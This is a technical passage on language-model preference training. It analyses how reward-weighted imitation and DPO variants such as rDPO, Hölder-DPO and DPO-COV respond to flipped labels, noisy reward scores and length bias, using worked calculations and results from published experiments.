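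None of these studies measured reward-weighted imitation.

### Memorization and narrow sources

Weighted imitation can make a model's answers less diverse even when forward KL works as intended. At a low weighting temperature, most of the weight may fall on one stored response per prompt, so the effective sample size is small. Repeated training can then lead the model to memorize that response.

Weights can also concentrate training on fewer sources. Suppose four models each wrote a quarter of the responses, and the reward model scores one model's responses 2 points higher than the others'. At β = 0.5, the higher-scoring model supplies 95 percent of the target, so training resembles imitating a single teacher. The large drop in Olmo 3 Think suggests that narrow sources can reduce variety even with millions of examples, though that experiment didn't use reward weights.

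### An experiment to separate the causes

A useful test would start with prompts that have several equally good answers of known frequency. The starting model would write all the stored responses, so that μ equals π_ref. Researchers would train models with exponential weights, DPO and a reverse-KL method at the same β, using accurate rewards and many judgements per pair. Because the target ratios are known, they could check whether each policy reached its target or became narrower.

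Repeating the test with models of different sizes, and saving checkpoints throughout training, would help identify the cause of the narrowing. If every method converged to the same narrow ratios, the target would be the cause. If reverse KL became narrower only in small models, the likely cause would be how it fits a target those models can't represent. If a large model reached the target ratios and then kept narrowing, the cause would be the training dynamics.

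A second set of weighted-imitation runs would keep the target fixed, vary the number of stored responses, and measure diversity on new prompts. This would show how much of the uniformity in the model's responses comes from memorization. For ordinary writing tasks, where the target ratios are unknown, researchers would have to compare the variety of good responses at equal quality and equal KL divergence from the starting model.

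## Sensitivity to wrong or noisy rankings

The targets described so far assume the rankings are correct, but judges make mistakes and reward models give wrong scores. *RE-PO* attributes wrong labels in large datasets to annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise, and careless or hostile feedback. Reversed labels, random score errors, and consistent biases affect the losses differently.

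### Disagreement and error

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) collected published estimates of how often preferences contradict a more trusted judgement. The rates were 19 to 37 percent for crowd workers, 15 to 41 percent for AI judges and 21 to 37 percent for reward models.

Not all noise in the rankings harms DPO, which learns the size of the reward gaps from how often judges disagree. On pairs drawn from the running example's data, judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model choose the worse of two different responses 21 percent of the time. The harm comes from errors that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't account for, such as labels recorded the wrong way round.

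Poor responses with correct labels are a separate problem. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) tested this by adding low-quality text to the data for the reference policy while leaving the DPO pairs unchanged. DPO then reached a clearly lower reward. Weighted imitation can give such text a small weight if the reward model scores it low.

### Random flips with unlimited data

Suppose that random mistakes reverse a share ε of the labels. The simplest form of imitation copies the recorded winner of two responses drawn from μ. With F(y) again as the share of μ that scores lower than y, and no ties, a response wins a correctly labelled comparison with probability F(y) and a reversed one with probability 1 − F(y), so the target is

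2μ(y)·[(1−ε)F(y) + ε(1−F(y))] = μ(y)·[2ε + 2(1−2ε)F(y)].

When a fraction ε = 0.2 of the labels are flipped, the weights range from 0.4 to 1.6 instead of from 0 to 2. The target becomes a mixture of the original data, with share 2ε, and the error-free target, so flips remove a share 2ε of the improvement over the data. In the example, the average reward falls from 1.45 without flips to 1.25 at ε = 0.2 and 1.05 at ε = 0.4. The target remains better than the data as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

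DPO fits the preference probabilities it observes. If the true probability is p, the observed one is

p′ = ε + (1−2ε)p.

At ε = 0.2, a true preference of 0.9 becomes 0.74, and the best-fitting gap in implicit reward falls from 2.20 to 1.05. Large gaps shrink more than small ones, and none can exceed log((1−ε)/ε), which is 1.39 here.

Because the gaps shrink unevenly, no set of rewards fits every pair in the example. The best fit assigns rewards of 0, 0.52, 1.02 and 1.43 to A, B, C and D. If π_ref equals μ and β = 1, DPO's optimum has an average reward of 1.39 instead of 1.85. Doubling β on error-free data would have almost the same effect, and halving β on the flipped data raises the average to 1.81. The same figures apply to exponential weights if their reward model was trained on the same labels.

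For IPO, randomly flipping preferences with probability ε is exactly equivalent to raising β to β/(1−2ε), because the best-fitting log-ratio gap is (1−2ε)(2p−1)/(2β). With enough data, random flips therefore mainly weaken selection, and a lower temperature can largely make up for them.

### Learning individual mistakes

Most datasets have only one judgement per pair. DPO's gradient is largest on pairs that the implicit reward orders opposite to their labels, and once the model has learned the general pattern, many of those pairs are mislabelled. If the model separates good from bad responses by an implicit reward gap of 2 and a fifth of the labels are wrong, the gradient factor is 0.88 on the mislabelled pairs and 0.12 on the others. The mislabelled fifth then accounts for 65 percent of the total gradient weight.

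A model that could learn only general patterns would stop at a gap of 1.39, where the two pushes balance. A language model can also memorize particular pairs, which keeps lowering the loss. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, only DPO's implicit reward memorized flipped labels, so weights from an explicit reward model may reproduce fewer individual labeling mistakes.

A model trained by weighted imitation can also memorize a response that a judge wrongly chose, but the response's weight doesn't grow as the model's ranking diverges from the label. The damage is limited to copying the worse of two stored responses. In DPO, a flipped label lowers the better response's probability, and the objective sets no limit on how far it can fall.

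### Correcting for a known error rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, study how to correct the loss when developers know ε. Let L(a, b) be the DPO loss for preferring a to b. An earlier method, conservative DPO (cDPO), smooths each label:

(1−ε)·L(y_w, y_l) + ε·L(y_l, y_w).

Label smoothing gives a pair with one judgement a finite target gap, which is 1.39 at ε = 0.2. When a pair has many judgements, however, the observed preference rate already reflects disagreement, and smoothing weakens the preference a second time. At the same ε, an observed rate of 0.74 becomes 0.64, and the target gap falls from 1.05 to 0.59.

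Their own method, robust DPO (rDPO), subtracts the second term instead:

[(1−ε)·L(y_w, y_l) − ε·L(y_l, y_w)]/(1−2ε).

Averaged over random flips, this loss equals the DPO loss on correct labels, so the best-fitting gap returns to 2.20. The loss does this by adding ε/(1−2ε) to every pair's gradient factor, or 1/3 at ε = 0.2. Mislabelled pairs therefore push the model harder in the wrong direction than in ordinary DPO, but correct pairs get the same increase and outnumber them.

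rDPO's correction for wrong labels increases variance. Chowdhury and colleagues show that rDPO needs roughly 1/(1−2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with correct labels, where ε is the probability that a label is flipped. That is 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2 and 25 times at ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.2, the gradient factor never falls below 1/3, so the loss has no minimum if each pair has only one judgement and the model can fit each pair separately. The proof avoids this by assuming that the model's scores are bounded.

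Chowdhury and colleagues extend the correction to full rankings by assuming that a mistake is equally likely to produce any order other than the true one. With four responses, that makes a complete reversal as likely as swapping the top two. Real judges probably swap closely ranked responses more often than they reverse the whole order.

### Discounting suspicious pairs

Other methods limit the influence of pairs that look mislabelled, without needing to know ε. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, build on a method by Bukharin and colleagues that adds an adjustable noise term to each pair's reward gap and penalizes its size in proportion to λ. With the noise term set to its best value, DPO's gradient factor is capped at λ. If λ = 0.1, every pair with a gap below 2.2 gets the same weight in the gradient, so a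 mislabelled fifth of the data contributes only about a fifth of the total weight. Their full method, DPO-COV, also adds an imitation term on preferred responses to limit over-optimization, and a correction for length.

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, argue that capping a flipped pair's influence isn't enough, and that the influence should approach zero as the pair becomes more extreme. Statisticians call this property redescending. Their loss, Hölder-DPO, achieves it by multiplying the pair's influence by σ(m)^γ, where m is the implicit reward of the recorded winner minus that of the loser. With γ = 2, a flipped pair with m = −5 keeps only about 0.004 percent of its influence.

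They state that DPO, IPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO all lack this property. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* proposes Dr. DPO, which minimizes −β′ log E[σ(m)^(1/β′)]. The gradient of this objective weights each pair's DPO gradient by σ(m)^(1/β′), up to a shared factor. This weight also approaches zero for extreme flipped pairs, so the claim seems too strong for Dr. DPO.

Discounting assumes that the model can identify wrong labels. Fujisawa and colleagues' theory requires the true preference model to assign almost no probability to flipped pairs. This is reasonable when one response is much better, but if judges prefer one response only 60 percent of the time, a flipped label still has a probability of 0.4. A mistaken model may also discount correct labels.

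### Experiments with flipped labels

Gao and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model with DPO on summarization and dialogue. They sampled eight responses per prompt, grouped them into pairs, and labelled the pairs with an 11-billion-parameter gold reward model, adding errors at rates from 5 to 50 percent. When the error rate was below 30 percent, raising it by ten percentage points lowered the win rate over the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40 percent, the same increase could lower the win rate by 20 to 30 points.

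DPO still improved the model when 45 percent of the labels were wrong, but at 50 percent the win rate fell below one half. With unlimited data, random labels would leave the starting model unchanged, so the decline suggests that DPO was learning individual labeling mistakes. Raising β didn't help, and increasing dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting, made results worse.

Keeping only pairs with a clear difference in reward helped when errors were concentrated on close pairs, even though the best threshold removed over half the data. It didn't help with random flips, which are equally common on easy and hard pairs. The filter used the gold reward model, which developers wouldn't have, so the benefit in practice would probably be smaller.

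Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40 percent of 10,000 pairs of film reviews and trained GPT-2 Large to write positive ones. A sentiment classifier gave these average rewards after 1,000 steps:

| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| DPO, correct labels | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |
| SLiC | 0.90 |
| rDPO | 0.99 |

IPO's result may be partly due to temperature, since flipping labels at this rate has the same effect on its target as multiplying β by five. An explicit reward model did not prevent the problem by itself. PPO with a reward model fitted to the flipped labels scored 0.78, and applying the rDPO correction to the reward model raised the score to 0.94. Weighted imitation could take its scores from a reward model corrected in the same way.

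rDPO's near-perfect result did not hold up in a similar test. Fujisawa and colleagues used the same kind of reviews, model and classifier, and found that Hölder-DPO did better than rDPO at every error rate. Hölder-DPO's own average at 40 percent was 0.94. They also trained larger models on multilingual conversations with 40 percent of the labels flipped. These are the win rates against the dataset's preferred responses, with GPT-4 as the judge:

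| Method | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

Hölder-DPO can also estimate how many labels are wrong and identify likely mistakes. Its estimate for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data was about 25 percent, but the estimate depends on γ. On the film reviews, where the true rate was 40 percent, it was 24 percent at γ = 2 and 41 percent at γ = 6. Many of the flagged pairs had harmful prompts that a model should refuse, but both responses supplied information, so judges had no consistent basis for choosing. After Fujisawa and colleagues removed the flagged pairs, ordinary DPO did better than Hölder-DPO had done on the full dataset.

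Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on a dataset of about 7,000 pairs, then repeated the training after changing 25 percent of the labels. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Original labels | 25% changed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.92% | 4.92% |
| DPO | 6.29% | 6.03% |
| DPO with imitation | 5.50% | 5.92% |
| DPO with length correction | 7.30% | 6.38% |
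| DPO with noise term | 7.04% | 6.80% |
| DPO-COV, all three | 7.61% | 6.50% |

DPO-COV led on the original labels but did worse than the version with only the noise term on the changed ones. DPO-COV used λ = 0.7, which hardly limits the gradient, while the other version used λ = 0.1. But with 805 test prompts, a win rate near 7 percent has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the experiment can't reliably rank the methods.

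None of these experiments tested reward-weighted imitation or imitation of only the chosen responses, so the argument that imitation would be safer is still theoretical. The closest method tested was DPO with imitation. It was the only method whose score did not fall when the labels changed, but its rise was well within the margin of error. When labels are flipped at random, the evidence moderately favours removing suspicious pairs or limiting their influence over using plain DPO.

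### Noisy scores

Weighted imitation also depends on the size of the scores. Suppose each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. On average, the error multiplies every exponential weight by exp(s²/(2β²)). This factor is the same for all responses, so it cancels, and with unlimited data the target doesn't change.

With a finite dataset, the problem is variance. The errors multiply the effective sample size by

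exp(−s²/β²),

which is 0.37 at s = 1 and β = 1, but only 0.018 at β = 0.5. In the example at β = 0.5, errors this large would cut the effective sample from about 150 of every thousand stored responses to fewer than three. Training then copies the few responses whose scores happened to be far too high.

Averaging several independent scores for each response helps a great deal. With four scores, the factor at β = 0.5 rises from 0.018 to 0.37. Scoring a response four times with the same deterministic reward model would not help, because every score would have the same error.

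If the errors are larger for some responses than for others, they no longer cancel, and this leads to the risk-seeking that de Vries and colleagues described. At β = 0.5, a response whose score has an error of 1 gets on average 6.8 times the weight of an equally good response whose score has an error of 0.2, and more data doesn't correct this.

Selecting by rank limits both problems, because noise in the scores doesn't change the largest weight or the effective sample size in best-of-k imitation. The noise still causes some wrong choices. A higher temperature or a cap on the weights also helps, but weakens selection.

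DPO responds differently to the same errors. If a pair's label comes from comparing two noisy scores with s = 1, the worse response is labeled better 24 percent of the time when the true gap is 1 and 2 percent of the time when it is 3. With many comparisons, DPO would fit gaps of about 1.2 and 4.1, so moderate score noise doesn't shrink the gaps it targets. Exact scores would be worse in one respect, because repeated comparisons of a pair would always agree.

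This suggests that errors on close pairs should do less harm than random flips. But Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between the two at the same overall error rate. High error rates require large score errors, which also reverse pairs with wide gaps.

By these calculations, DPO or rank-based imitation is therefore a better choice for noisy scores than exponential weights at a low temperature. No experiment on fixed language data appears to have compared them.

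When Du and colleagues tried to train VAR on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the reward model often wrongly scored the chosen response below the rejected one. They write that this significantly compromised their method, but they give no figures for the size of the effect. They switched to the OffsetBias dataset for their main experiments.

A disagreement between a score and a label doesn't show which is wrong. Weighting by the score corrects the mistake if the label is wrong, but favors the worse response if the score is wrong. At β = 1, a chosen response that scores 1 point below the rejected one gets only 37 percent as much weight. This also bears on the earlier question of whether the reward cancels from VAR's weights, because if wrong scores did harm training through those weights, the reward can't have cancelled completely in practice.

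### Errors in one direction

Du and colleagues blame many of the wrong scores on biases such as a preference for long answers. Collecting more responses doesn't average out such biases. If a reward model adds 0.5 points for every 100 tokens, a response 200 tokens longer than an equally good one gets an extra point. At β = 0.5, exponential weighting then multiplies the odds of the longer response over the shorter one by 7.4, compared with their odds in the data.

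When judges favor longer answers, DPO also learns to favor them, and it can extend this preference to answers longer than any in the dataset. The average length of the weighted-imitation target can't exceed the length of the longest stored response. Du and colleagues found longer answers after DPO, which fits this account, but OffsetBias counters length bias, so their result doesn't show how either method would respond to strongly biased rankings.

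Corrections for random flips don't fix consistent biases in the labels. rDPO assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, but a length bias mainly reverses pairs in which the worse response is longer. Hölder-DPO looks for labels that are improbable under the model, but a consistent bias is easy to learn, so the labels it produces soon become probable. Filtering by a biased reward model's confidence can even increase the share of biased pairs.

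A better approach is to model the bias explicitly. Chen and colleagues do this by changing the implicit reward to

ω|y| + β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where |y| is the length of the response in tokens. Length then explains part of the recorded preference, so the policy doesn't have to. With their setting of ω = 0.0005, a difference of 200 tokens accounts for only 0.1 of the reward gap. On the original labels, the average output length was 706 with this correction and 709 with ordinary DPO, so the experiment provides little evidence that the correction reduces length.

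Weighted imitation could correct for length bias by subtracting a length term from each score before computing the weights. With either method, developers have to know about the bias and estimate its size. If they can't, they need different judges or new data, because changing the loss won't reveal an error that all the rankings share.
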